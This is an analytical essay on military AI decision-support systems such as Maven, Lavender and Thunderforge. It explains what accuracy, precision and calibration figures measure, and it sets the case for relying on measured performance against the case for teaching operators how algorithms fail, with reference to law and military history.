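# Qualitative understanding and accuracy figures in military decisions made with AI

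## What military decision-support systems tell their users and what an accuracy figure measures

A military decision-support system is software that gives its user an identification, a prediction or a recommendation, which the user may accept or reject. An International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) report describes such systems as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions. The human decision distinguishes them from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input.

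Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stop Saying "AI"* that armed forces and others have used decision-support software since the 1970s. The early versions relied on intricate decision trees that specialists wrote by hand, while developers now train much of the software on large volumes of data. A patient reader could trace an early system's output back to a rule, but a trained model usually has no such list of rules, so its users depend more on performance tests. The larger systems also do more than advise. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) list six functions in *Beyond Targeting*, from merging sensor reports, logistics data and chat messages into one body of information to issuing the orders that carry out a decision.

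The operator is anyone who uses the system's output in a military decision, such as an analyst at a screen or the commander who orders a strike. Suppose an alert marks a vehicle as a missile launcher, and the operator knows the system is "90 per cent accurate". What else the operator should know before acting depends partly on what kind of output the alert is and partly on what the 90 per cent measures.

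### Objects, targets and plans

The simplest output identifies an object, for example as a vehicle or a building. The best-known system in use that does this is the US military's Maven Smart System, a map-based platform built by the data company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite images or drone video and mark them with a yellow box on the user's screen. Human analysts review and validate the labels. A user can then select a detected object and compare the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or weapon that could strike it. Every US combatant command (the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport) had licences by early 2026, and American forces used the system in that year's war with Iran. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with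 NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that NATO's own version became fully operational on 22 June 2026. In October the US Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

Operators can often check an object label before they act, for example by looking at the same picture, asking for a second sensor, or waiting for the vehicle to move. But a correct label is not enough to justify an attack. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, identifies the three men inside as farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected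 the survivor's claim. If Shabibi's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside or whether there were grounds to attack them.

A target recommendation goes further and proposes a particular person or place for attack. The Israeli military's Lavender system became the standard example after *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reported that the army had used it to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects. Wood and colleagues describe it as a database that combines patterns of phone calls, messaging records, social-media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person and ranks people by that score. They note that public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. The Israeli military says that trained people make its targeting decisions (The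 Jerusalem Post, *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*).

Whether someone belongs to an armed group is a matter of fact, so an operator could in principle check it. Because a photograph can't show membership, the operator has to assemble evidence from intercepts, informants and records, some of which may be the same data that produced the score. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that recommendations are difficult to verify independently under time pressure. No evidence could verify the part of the recommendation that places this person before others on the list, because that is a judgement about priorities.

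Plans and predictions are the hardest to check. Thunderforge, a system that Scale AI and its partners are building with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, drafts operations plans, runs automated wargames of alternative courses of action and compares their advantages and risks (DefenseScoop, 2025). US Indo-Pacific Command was about to use it in the second half of its Pacific Sentry exercise (Defense One, 2025). The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, a similar experimental program meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds.

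An officer can check some parts of a plan, such as whether a bridge exists or a truck has the range, but can't check the central forecast the same way, because the enemy responds only after the decision and nobody ever learns how the rejected plans would have turned out. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) distinguish predictions based on physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land, from predictions of what people will do, for which there are no accurate models and little direct data. Some of the uncertainty also cannot be reduced. Even after a thousand flips of a fair coin establish that heads comes up half the time, the next flip is as uncertain as before. Probasco and colleagues add that few tactical or operational models outside the physics-based ones have ever been adequately validated, and that armed forces use them anyway, partly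 because they help to structure a decision.

Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a marketing piece for work that includes Thunderforge, gives planning time saved as its headline number, not a share of right answers. It is hard to see how anyone could compute such a share for plans. Accuracy figures apply mostly to object identification and, with more difficulty, to target recommendation.

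### How a test produces an accuracy figure

To test a classifier (an algorithm that sorts cases into categories), evaluators collect cases whose correct category they already know, or believe they know, and which the developers did not use in training. They run the classifier on each case, compare its answer with that category, and calculate accuracy figures by counting the results.

Take a test with 500 missile launchers and 500 civilian lorries. The classifier flags 450 of the launchers and, wrongly, 50 of the lorries.

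| | Flagged as launcher | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Lorries | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Four different measures come out of this table:

- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the algorithm gets right. It was right about 450 launchers and 450 lorries, so accuracy is 900/1,000, or 90 per cent.
- Sensitivity is the share of real targets that it flags: 450/500, or 0.90.
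- The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags: 50/500, or 0.10.
- Precision is the share of its alerts that are real targets: 450/500, or 90 per cent.

Accuracy, sensitivity and precision measure different things. They are all 90 per cent here only because the test had equal numbers of launchers and lorries and the classifier made equal numbers of each mistake. Two other classifiers could have the same accuracy with different errors. A more cautious one might flag 400 launchers and no lorries, so that every alert is correct but one launcher in five is missed. A more eager one might flag all 500 launchers and 100 lorries, so that no launcher is missed but one alert in six points at a civilian lorry. A commander who fears a missile attack and one who fears killing lorry drivers would choose differently between these two classifiers, but neither could use accuracy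 to choose, because it is the same for both.

The two are often the same software with different settings. Many classifiers score each case and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more launchers but also more lorries, so whoever sets it has to decide whether it is worse to miss a launcher or to flag a lorry.

The test also fixes the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the algorithm examines, at one half. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Lorries outnumber missile launchers on almost all roads, so precision is likely to be lower there than in the test.

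Published accuracy figures seldom come with the full table of results. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into its combat trials, Maven's first algorithm was about 80 per cent accurate on people, vehicles and types of building. That figure doesn't show whether the errors were mostly missed objects or false detections, or whether the algorithm did better on buildings than on people.

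The "90 per cent accuracy" that reporters attach to Lavender is a clearer case of precision being reported as accuracy. Abraham's sources, in a passage that iSideWith reproduces, said that about two weeks into the war intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the system had selected. They judged its identification of a Hamas affiliation correct in 90 per cent of cases, and the army then authorised sweeping use of its lists. Since the staff sampled only people the system had already picked, they measured precision, which uses only the first column of the table. Such a check can't reveal how many members the system missed, or what share of all the civilians it examined were wrongly marked. The check was reasonable, since precision is arguably the measure that matters most to someone assessing a single name from the list. But by the army's own count,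 about one selected person in ten had no such affiliation.

### The score on a single alert

Many systems also attach a confidence score to each output. This score is the algorithm's estimate of how likely that output is to be correct, whereas tested accuracy measures how often the system was right over many cases. Both tend to appear as percentages, and operators can easily confuse them. Besides the 90 per cent accuracy figure from the sample, Lavender gives each person a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group, according to the NZ Herald.

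A confidence score is useful to the extent that it is well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the classifier is right. If 200 of the 500 alerts in the launcher test carried a score of 0.99 and the other 300 a score of 0.84, good calibration would mean that about 198 of the first group and 252 of the second were real launchers. The total would still be 450 and the overall precision 90 per cent, but the operator would know that an alert from the first group is wrong about once in a hundred times and one from the second about once in six. If all 500 alerts had carried a score of 0.99, the classifier would have been overconfident, since only 450 of them were right.

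Good calibration is not enough by itself. A classifier that gave every alert a score of 0.90 would be perfectly calibrated in this test, but the operator couldn't use the scores to tell a strong alert from a weak one. Evaluators also establish calibration by testing, so, like accuracy, it can fail to hold when conditions change. Users of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also mistake fluent prose for a confidence score. Probasco and colleagues point out that these models produce confidently worded falsehoods and made-up justifications for their recommendations, and that such justifications have led users to accept more wrong recommendations.

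### What the numbers leave out

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which an algorithm is used and those in which it was trained and tested. Probasco and colleagues illustrate it with software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston might not work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks very different. They add that operators can sometimes notice when performance drops, but not always.

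A failure condition is a specific, describable circumstance, such as snow or old imagery, in which the algorithm errs more than usual. It can exist inside the original test, without any shift. If most of the 50 wrongly flagged lorries were carrying long pipes under tarpaulins, the overall false-positive rate of 0.10 would be too high for ordinary lorries and much too low for pipe carriers. An operator who had only the overall rate would have no reason to treat the two differently.

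Qualitative understanding means knowing what an algorithm responds to, what it cannot take into account, and when it fails. An operator using the imaginary classifier might know that it responds to a vehicle's length and outline, that it has no access to the report on the operator's desk about a pipeline under construction nearby, and that it does badly with covered loads. These facts are not numerical, although evaluators could attach numbers to some of them.

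This knowledge is useful only if it changes how operators use the advice. Operators can follow a system's advice more than its reliability warrants, which is called automation bias, or reject it more than its reliability warrants, which is called algorithm aversion. Probasco and colleagues describe the extreme form of automation bias, in which users assume the machine is right even when their own senses indicate otherwise, and cite documented cases of people deferring to the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

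That last standard is demanding. An operator who accepts all 500 alerts in the launcher test will be right 450 times, which may well be better than an unaided analyst could do. To improve on that, the operator has to pick out the 50 lorries without rejecting too many launchers. There are three positions on how to do this. The first is that operators should decide by measured performance, and follow the system wherever tests show that this leads to fewer or less serious errors than the alternatives. The second is that armed forces should teach operators the algorithm's limits, so that they can recognise cases in which its overall record is misleading. The third is that the human and the machine form one system, and that evaluators should judge the decisions they produce together.

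## The case for deciding by measured performance

An operator who overrides a system substitutes another judgement, which also has an error rate. In the launcher test, 450 of the 500 alerts were right. Suppose an operator rejects 60 alerts, of which 20 are lorries and 40 are launchers. That takes real skill, since rejecting 60 alerts at random would have caught only about six lorries. But the total number of errors still rises from 100 to 120, because the operator removes 20 false alerts and adds 40 missed launchers. The total falls only if more than half of the rejected alerts are false.

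People who would decide by measured performance think that operators seldom manage this, and that operators who keep no record of their overrides can't know whether they do. The total number of errors isn't all that matters, since commanders may weigh the two kinds differently. The most careful version of the position leaves that weighing to the commander and most of the rest to the machine.

### Probabilities for the machine, values for the commander

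In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, three US Air Force officers, DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), argue that a life-and-death decision has several steps. In their view, the useful question is whether a human or an algorithm should take each step, not which of them should make the whole decision. Their example is a fighter pilot hunting a surface-to-air missile system.

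1. List the alternatives. The pilot can attack from long range, which is safer, or from close in, which is more likely to succeed.
2. Define the outcomes. The pilot may destroy the system or fail, and may survive or die, which makes four possible results.
3. Estimate the probabilities, meaning how likely each result is under each alternative.
4. Set the values. Someone has to say what each result is worth, in a single unit that covers the military gain as well as the lives of the pilot, enemy combatants and bystanders.

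The expected value of an alternative is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The rational choice is the alternative with the highest expected value. DeWees and colleagues would have algorithms list the alternatives and outcomes and estimate the probabilities, with occasional human input, but only humans would set the values. They don't expect pilots to do these calculations in the cockpit, and they grant that "rational" here means only that a choice fits the values someone has stated. Those values may be bad, and a good decision can still turn out badly.

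A machine can use the commander's values only as numbers. In one illustration, a commander assigns 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. The commander should then be indifferent between sinking one carrier without loss and sinking two carriers but losing two jets, since both total 1,000 points. If the commander strongly prefers one of these results, the points need adjusting.

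Suppose an algorithm then estimates that a close attack would have a 70 per cent chance of sinking a carrier and a 40 per cent chance of losing a jet, and that for a long-range attack the chances would be 50 and 10 per cent. The close attack is worth 0.7 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 500 = 500 points and the long-range attack 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 500 = 450, so the commander should attack from close in. Another commander, who puts the loss of a jet at −1,000, would get 300 points for the close attack and 400 for the long-range one, and would stay at long range. The two commanders can accept the same probabilities and still disagree about what a jet and its pilot are worth.

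According to DeWees and colleagues, decision-makers should not replace an algorithm's probabilities with their own. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind rather than by how often it has happened, and most can't correctly combine even two conditional probabilities. Humans may be better at noticing that unrepresentative training data has biased an algorithm, but even then they should depart from its estimates only in "marginal" ways.

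DeWees and colleagues don't say how large a marginal departure is. In the carrier example, a commander who lowered the 70 per cent to 60 would bring the close attack down to 400 points and reverse the decision. This weakens the rule less than it might seem to, because by the algorithm's estimates the two attacks differ by only 50 points, and choosing the wrong one would do little harm. Small adjustments can reverse close decisions like this one, but not those where the algorithm estimates a large difference between the options.

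The values are arguably the weaker part of the scheme. A fixed value per carrier implies that sinking the second is worth exactly as much as sinking the first, which is unlikely if the enemy has only two. A commander could assign values to combinations of results instead, but the list would soon become very long. Having humans set the values also doesn't guarantee that a human looks at each attack. DeWees and colleagues point out that commanders can set the values in advance, so that subordinates, and potentially autonomous machines, can act on them when the commander is absent. They regard this as an advantage, provided someone can trace each trade-off back to the commander who made it.

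### Experts against formulas

A long line of research, mostly in psychology, supports the advice to stay close to a statistical estimate. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' judgements about what would happen to a person with predictions from a formula that combined the evidence in the same way every time. He found about twenty studies comparing the two, on questions such as who would succeed in training, recover from psychosis or break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

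In a 2000 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies), William Grove and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, covering 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 per cent, with the rest roughly even. Formulas were still more accurate when the experts were more experienced.

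The formula's average advantage of 10 per cent is modest, and ties were common, but it rarely did much worse than the experts, which matters more for policy. An organisation that had to choose between formula and expert in advance, without knowing what kind of case it would face, would do better to follow the formula. Meehl accepted that an expert should overrule the formula when a rare and decisive fact lies outside the evidence it uses.

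How much of this carries over to war depends on the task. Identifying vehicles in images is fairly similar to the problems in these studies, because similar cases recur and somebody can often establish the right answer afterwards. Forecasting what an enemy commander will do is much less similar. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) contrast financial firms, whose constant trading keeps testing their algorithms, with armed forces, which meet their adversaries only occasionally. The effects of a military decision may take a long time to appear, and by then many other things have influenced them. Balis and O'Neill add that even when a situation resembles a past one, there is seldom enough comparable data to reason about probabilities. Unlike most patients, an enemy also has a strong reason to act in ways the formula will get wrong.

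Commanders, like algorithms, learn from feedback, so a war that provides too little to train an algorithm may also provide too little to train a commander's intuition. The research gives good support for relying on accuracy figures in repeated identification tasks. It gives little reason to trust either the software's percentage or the commander's intuition in rare decisions about an opponent's next move.

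### The standard that soldiers have to meet

General John Murray, a former head of US Army Futures Command, compared human gunners with the target-recognition algorithms that the Army had been training. According to Warrior Maven's *Future of War Will Be Hyperactive Battlefields*, Murray recalled that soldiers in the mechanised infantry learned to identify enemy vehicles from flash cards. A young soldier who got 80 per cent of thirty cards right went into the gunner's seat of "a very lethal vehicle". Warrior Maven's *Warfare Commander Says AI Will Dominate Future Hyperactive Battlefield* gives the same standard for the soldier who fires an Abrams tank's 120 mm gun.

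The argument is that the Army has long accepted one error in five from gunners, so anyone who would reject an algorithm that made fewer errors on the same cards has to explain why the gunners were acceptable. The soldiers' 30-card test was also weak evidence of skill. A soldier who could recognise only 70 per cent of vehicles would still get 24 or more cards right about one time in six, whereas evaluators can test an algorithm on thousands of images.

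Edgar Jatho and Joshua Kroll have disputed that a soldier's score and an algorithm's score mean the same thing, but the comparison has problems even for people who are content to go by scores. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021) accept human performance as a reasonable minimum when a machine takes over a task that people already do, but they point out how much else must stay the same for the risk to stay the same. A human and a machine with equal error rates may make mistakes on different images, the human perhaps on those taken in poor light and the machine on those of crowded scenes. If the images taken in poor light matter most, the commander can learn little from equal overall scores.

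The number of cases matters too. Ish and colleagues imagine an office whose staff check a sample of intelligence reports for objectivity. If software with the same false-positive rate checks every report, many more analysts will receive an undeserved bad mark. Similarly, a gunner looks at the vehicles in front of one tank, while an algorithm connected to satellites and drones may scan every vehicle in a province.

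The human standard can also be too strict. Without a way to weigh missed targets against false alarms, evaluators can be sure that a machine is better than a human only if it produces fewer of both. A machine that raises slightly more false alarms but misses far fewer incoming missiles would fail that test, though most commanders would presumably want it.

### Starting from the machine

Balis and O'Neill suggest that a headquarters could use AI by default and assign people only where law, policy or ethics requires them or where they are better suited to the task. Armed forces usually start instead with the way people do a job and ask which parts they could automate.

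One reason Balis and O'Neill give is speed. Most missile defence systems can already detect and destroy an incoming weapon without human intervention, because people respond too slowly. Balis and O'Neill judge that in most cases the risk of responding late, or not at all, may exceed the risk of an occasional accident. They add that these systems work within narrow limits and only after rigorous testing. They also report that a British armoured infantry brigade used automation to make parts of its planning ten times faster. This is evidence that the software was fast, but not that it produced better plans.

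They also doubt that users need an explanation of each output. In their account, an explanation is a story about a decision, and a convincing story can be false. Rigorous testing may therefore be enough to justify using an advanced system even if nobody can follow its reasoning. In one of their examples, which doesn't involve AI, French parachute regiments lost confidence when the army introduced machines to pack their parachutes. Their confidence returned partly because of a rule that the machine's supervisor had to jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed. The rule gave the regiments some evidence that the parachutes opened, but no explanation of how the machine packed them.

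Parachutes are easy to test, however, and Balis and O'Neill concede that nobody yet has a satisfactory way to test systems that keep learning. Without adequate testing, they say, trust in software that nobody can interpret would be blind. Their presumption in favour of machines therefore depends on how good the measurements are. They also want commanders to understand their artificial teammates well enough to challenge them.

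### Building the tools to measure accuracy

In *Artificial Intelligence and War* (2025), a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, Kuntz describes how the Pentagon should develop tools to measure and reduce algorithms' errors. Some programmes had excellent measures of their own, but in mid-2025 Kuntz saw no sign of any that applied across the department.

Kuntz is most concerned with a network covering a whole theatre of war, which would identify hundreds or thousands of enemy targets, assign weapons to them and fire, either on a human order or under rules approved by humans beforehand. Kuntz thinks the United States needs something like this to stop a fast invasion, for example of Taiwan. A person overseeing the network would face great complexity and extreme time pressure, and without better analytical tools their oversight might not mean much. People therefore have to do much of the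 judging before the battle, by predicting how the algorithms will perform. This seems a stronger argument for measurement than any comparison with flash cards, because it applies whether or not a human gives the final order.

CSIS's *Help Wanted*, Kuntz's later summary of the proposal, describes tools for three settings. A soldier in the field needs to know how accurate an algorithm is against the tank in view. Senior leaders in a command centre need a prediction of how well the algorithm will perform in an operation that has not begun. Defence officials need ways to represent AI in wargames, where they can try new methods of fighting.

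Kuntz proposes that the defence secretary set up a competition to build such tools. A few of the combatant commands and a reorganised Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon's central AI body, would each develop their own, and after a few years the secretary would choose the most useful set for the whole department. Kuntz also wants targeting software to have a required confidence level that commanders can adjust. For example, if students from a civilian school are visiting an isolated military base, the commander could require a higher score before the software marks anything there as a target. DeWees and colleagues want a similar division of labour, in which the machine provides the probability and the commander decides how much certainty is needed when civilian lives are at risk.

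Kuntz thinks users need more than numbers, though. They should also know the generic errors of AI, which Kuntz traces to the training data, the type of algorithm, and the way people interpret the result. An algorithm might identify Russian tanks almost perfectly and still be the wrong one to use, because a member of the American coalition is driving Russian tanks. An accuracy test on pictures of tanks would not reveal this problem, so soldiers would have to know that the algorithm recognises a model of tank but not whose side the crew is on. Kuntz therefore wants units to practise spotting the conditions that break an algorithm's assumptions during training exercises. Kuntz, whose plan for measuring accuracy is the most detailed, agrees on this point with the people who would teach operators the limits of AI.

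### Choosing the number by its effect on the mission

Critics charge that people who decide by measured performance end up trusting one crude number. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, a study of AI in military planning, argues that war cannot be reduced to purely mathematical estimates. One of its examples of past blunders is the body count. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War, tried to measure progress by counting enemy dead.

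Ish and colleagues agree that a badly chosen number misleads, and their RAND report describes how to choose a better one. Evaluators should start with the mission and ask what the next person in the process will do with the system's output. They then work out how a false alarm or a miss would affect that person's work, and pick a measure that reflects those effects. They should do this before anyone builds the system, because engineers will optimise whatever measure the buyer names.

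Ish and colleagues give the example of an imagery analyst who receives 10,000 images a day, of which ten are useful, and has time to look at 100. Choosing at random, the analyst would find one useful image every ten days. They imagine two systems that could help by flagging images that look useful. The numbers of flagged images below follow from the error rates they assume.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
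|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 99% |
| Sensitivity | 62% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 1% |
| Images flagged per day | about 206 | about 101 |
| Useful images among those flagged | about 6 | 1 |
| Useful images found in 100 looks | 3 | 1 |

The less accurate system finds three times as many useful images. The other system scores higher on accuracy because 9,990 of the 10,000 images are useless, so the score depends almost entirely on correctly ignoring them. A program that flagged nothing would be 99.9 per cent accurate. The bottom row gives the number that matters to the analyst, which depends on the analyst's time as well as on the software. Ish and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the system should flag exactly as many images as the analyst can review, so a unit that loses staff should reset the threshold.

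This method also doesn't require anyone to put a value on a missed image. Ish and colleagues calculate how many useful items an analyst would find for each amount of time spent looking, and leave whoever runs the unit to decide how much time to spend. With one of their demonstration systems, an analyst who reviews 20 per cent of the incoming items finds about 90 per cent of the useful ones, and finding nearly all of them would take twice the effort.

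Ish and colleagues doubt that a single scale of points, of the kind DeWees and colleagues want from commanders, would work here. A false alarm from a missile-warning system disrupts part of a base's normal working day, while a missed attack kills people. Ish and colleagues say these harms are not in the same units, so nobody can simply add them up. DeWees and colleagues could reply that whoever sets the alarm's threshold is weighing one harm against the other anyway, and should do it openly. Ish and colleagues come close to conceding this when they describe the choice of any single measure as an implicit statement about which errors are worse.

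The same reasoning applies to the missile launchers and lorries. If an alert only sends a drone for a second look, false alarms waste some flying time, but the operator can tolerate many of them. If the alert leads straight to a strike, a false alarm may kill a lorry driver. Kuntz similarly accepts lower accuracy from software that searches video for roadside bombs, because analysts will review what it finds without severe time pressure.

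The charge of trusting one crude number therefore fails against the best version of the position, but the method still has limits. It looks only one step ahead, and a measure of that step can stop reflecting the purpose of the whole effort, as the body count did. Ish and colleagues give a milder example from US intelligence, which has judged its collection programmes partly by how often analysts cite their reports. Citations show whether the reports satisfied their readers, but give little indication of whether they made the country safer. For software that draws its own conclusions from intelligence data, Ish and colleagues found no workable way to quantify the consequences of errors. They suggest holding reports written by such software to the same standards as reports by human analysts.

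## The case for teaching operators how the algorithm fails

Most advocates of teaching operators the algorithm's limits accept that a well-tested system can outperform a person on average. But an operator has to decide about a single alert, in a particular place and weather, and may know things about it that the evaluators could not have known. The arguments for teaching the limits come from computer science, economics, law and the history of the Vietnam War, and some are stronger than others.

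### The same flash cards, but different tasks

Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, respond to General Murray's comparison between gunners and target-recognition algorithms by arguing that the two do different jobs even when shown the same cards. A soldier who recognises a vehicle also works out why it might be a target, has a rough sense of how sure to be, and can usually make some sense of an unfamiliar scene. The algorithm matches the image to patterns from its training data and returns an answer even if none of them fits. The cards therefore test most of the algorithm's abilities but only a small part of the soldier's.

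Jatho and Kroll's evidence comes from computer vision. Models become less accurate when researchers test them on new images from the same source, while humans do about as well. Humans also cope much better with dirt or rain on the lens, electrical noise and missing parts of the picture. Training a model on one kind of distortion can bring it up to human level on that kind, but doesn't help with the others. The experiments they cite date from 2018 and 2020, and image models have improved a great deal since, so the gap is probably smaller now.

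They then imagine an algorithm that scores 98 per cent on a test where a trained human scores 88. If operators have no reason to think their situation is unusual, they can assume the algorithm is better there too, because 98 per cent is still the better bet. That assumption becomes questionable when they do have a reason. Suppose the test had 1,000 images, 30 of them from a camera with mud on its lens.

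| | Clear images (970) | Muddy images (30) | Whole test (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right | 960 (99%) | 20 (67%) | 980 (98%) |
| Soldier right | 854 (88%) | 26 (87%) | 880 (88%) |

A soldier who knew about the problem could follow the algorithm on clear images and ignore it on muddy ones. In conditions like those of the test, this would give 986 right answers, only six more than always following the algorithm. Knowing about the problem would help much more when mud is common. If half the images in a rainy month were muddy, the algorithm would be right about 83 per cent of the time, the soldier alone 87 per cent, and the soldier who switched between the two 93 per cent.

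The example also shows that the claim about different tasks goes too far. The two scores are comparable as measures of who does better on the cards. They differ in how well they predict performance elsewhere, which evaluators can investigate by testing on muddy images. Someone has to run those tests before anyone can teach soldiers how mud affects the algorithm, so this teaching depends on measurement.

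Jatho and Kroll also raise a problem for their own position. People who leave a task to a machine gradually lose the skill, as many drivers can no longer find their way without satellite navigation. A gunner who rarely identifies vehicles unaided may not stay 87 per cent accurate on muddy images. Knowing when the algorithm fails is useful only if the operator has something better to fall back on, such as a practised eye or a second sensor.

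### Prediction and judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) use economics to argue that machine learning will increase the demand for judgement by making prediction cheaper. They define prediction as filling in missing information from the data available, such as whether a shape under a net is a launcher, and judgement as deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. When bread becomes cheaper, people buy more butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect cheaper prediction to increase the demand for judgement in the same way, because someone has to decide what to do about each prediction.

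Sometimes people can make that decision in advance. If a diagnosis always leads to the same treatment, the developer of a medical AI can build the treatment into the software, and the doctor has little to add. But the right treatment for diabetes or depression depends on the patient, so a doctor has to use judgement each time. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by whether people can define the judgement in advance and by how much good data there is.

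| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement defined in advance | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgement | Humans and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | Humans have the advantage (strategy, command) |

They think that the conditions hardest for machines, poor data and difficult judgement, are also the most likely ones in military operations.

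DeWees and colleagues, who have the machine predict and the commander set the values, could accept nearly all of this. A commander who only sets values doesn't need to know how the algorithm fails. But Goldfarb and Lindsay also assign troops at the front to assess whether the data behind a prediction are reliable. The case for teaching the algorithm's limits depends on this task, which involves judging the prediction itself rather than the value of the outcomes.

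The best reason to give troops this task is that the enemy adapts. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a capable opponent to adopt tactics missing from the training data, or to tamper with the data. Evaluators can't measure accuracy against a tactic that nobody has used yet. Troops who watch the enemy every day may notice a new tactic first, and if they know what the algorithm responds to, they can judge whether the tactic is likely to fool it.

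Judgement is becoming more valuable, and humans may well be better at it than machines when information is poor, as Goldfarb and Lindsay believe, but people may still be wrong quite often. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that AI computes but does not judge, so humans should keep the decision to kill in close combat. But the article opens with a failure of human judgement. In 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, the snipers' reports and the machine-gun team all pointed the same way, so Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks that software that flagged contradictions between the sources might have changed the outcome.

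### What the law asks of a commander

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, allows attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. It forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and it requires all feasible precautions to avoid such harm. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* contains a study by Arthur Holland Michel and the ICRC's observations on it. In those observations, the ICRC says that the people who plan, order and carry out an attack must make these legal determinations themselves. They can use software to inform their decision, but they remain responsible for it.

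A technical indicator can't replace the determination because it measures something else. In one of Holland Michel's examples, a system is highly confident that a person is carrying a weapon. The system may be right, but hunters and police officers carry weapons too, so someone has to supply the assumption that connects carrying a weapon to being a lawful target. SKYNET, an American data-analysis program that used location and phone records, rated a well-known journalist as more likely to belong to Al Qaeda than many of its actual members. A reporter who covers an armed group may visit the same places and speak to the same people as a member. An indicator is even less help in applying the proportionality rule, because a score of 0.99 that a vehicle is a tank doesn't measure how many people live next to it or whether their deaths would be excessive.

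According to the ICRC, the users of a system must be able to understand and challenge its outputs in the circumstances in which they are using it. This includes three things that Holland Michel describes:

- uncertainties, such as gaps or errors in the data
- assumptions, which give the measured features their meaning
- biases, meaning kinds of case in which the system does systematically worse

The ICRC also wants users to have a second source to check against, enough time to think, and a real ability to disregard the output. It thinks a commander who relied only on one system's output would be unlikely to meet the duty to assess information from all available sources.

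Holland Michel goes further and imagines a series of strikes, all recommended by software, that harm no civilians. If nobody in the chain of command understood the software and everyone trusted it because of its record, the paper argues, that record alone would not prove that they had complied with the law. A defender of measured performance could reply that commanders also can't explain how a missile's fuse works, and rely on it because it has passed its tests. The reply works for facts about the system, since nothing in the ICRC's observations rules out learning a system's limits from a table of error rates for different conditions. But the record can't show that anyone weighed the expected harm to civilians, and testing the software doesn't replace that judgement.

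The legal argument is therefore strong against acting on a single figure, but weaker as an argument for training. Citing Holland Michel's study, the ICRC worries that users of very complex systems may be willing to account for the systems' limitations but unable to. If so, the law might require armed forces to choose simpler software or restrict the use of complex systems, since no course could give operators the understanding they need. A legal duty to assess outputs is also not evidence that operators who assess them will harm fewer civilians.

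### The body count

Vincenzo Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, argues in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* that organisations tend to focus on what they count at the expense of what matters. The American command in Vietnam relied on the body count because control of territory indicated little about who was winning. Units exaggerated the numbers to please their superiors, and even an accurate count would not have measured how determined the Viet Cong were to keep fighting. He cites historical work by General Douglas Kinnard, who found that only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the body count an effective measure of success.

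Gallitelli sees the same danger in COA-GPT, the US Army's experimental planning program. It awards a plan ten points for eliminating an enemy force or seizing key terrain, deducts ten when a friendly unit is lost or retreats, and counts the casualties on each side. A plan that kills the most enemies could look better than one that encircles them and avoids most of the fighting. The comparison with Vietnam works fairly well because in both cases points stand in for success in war.

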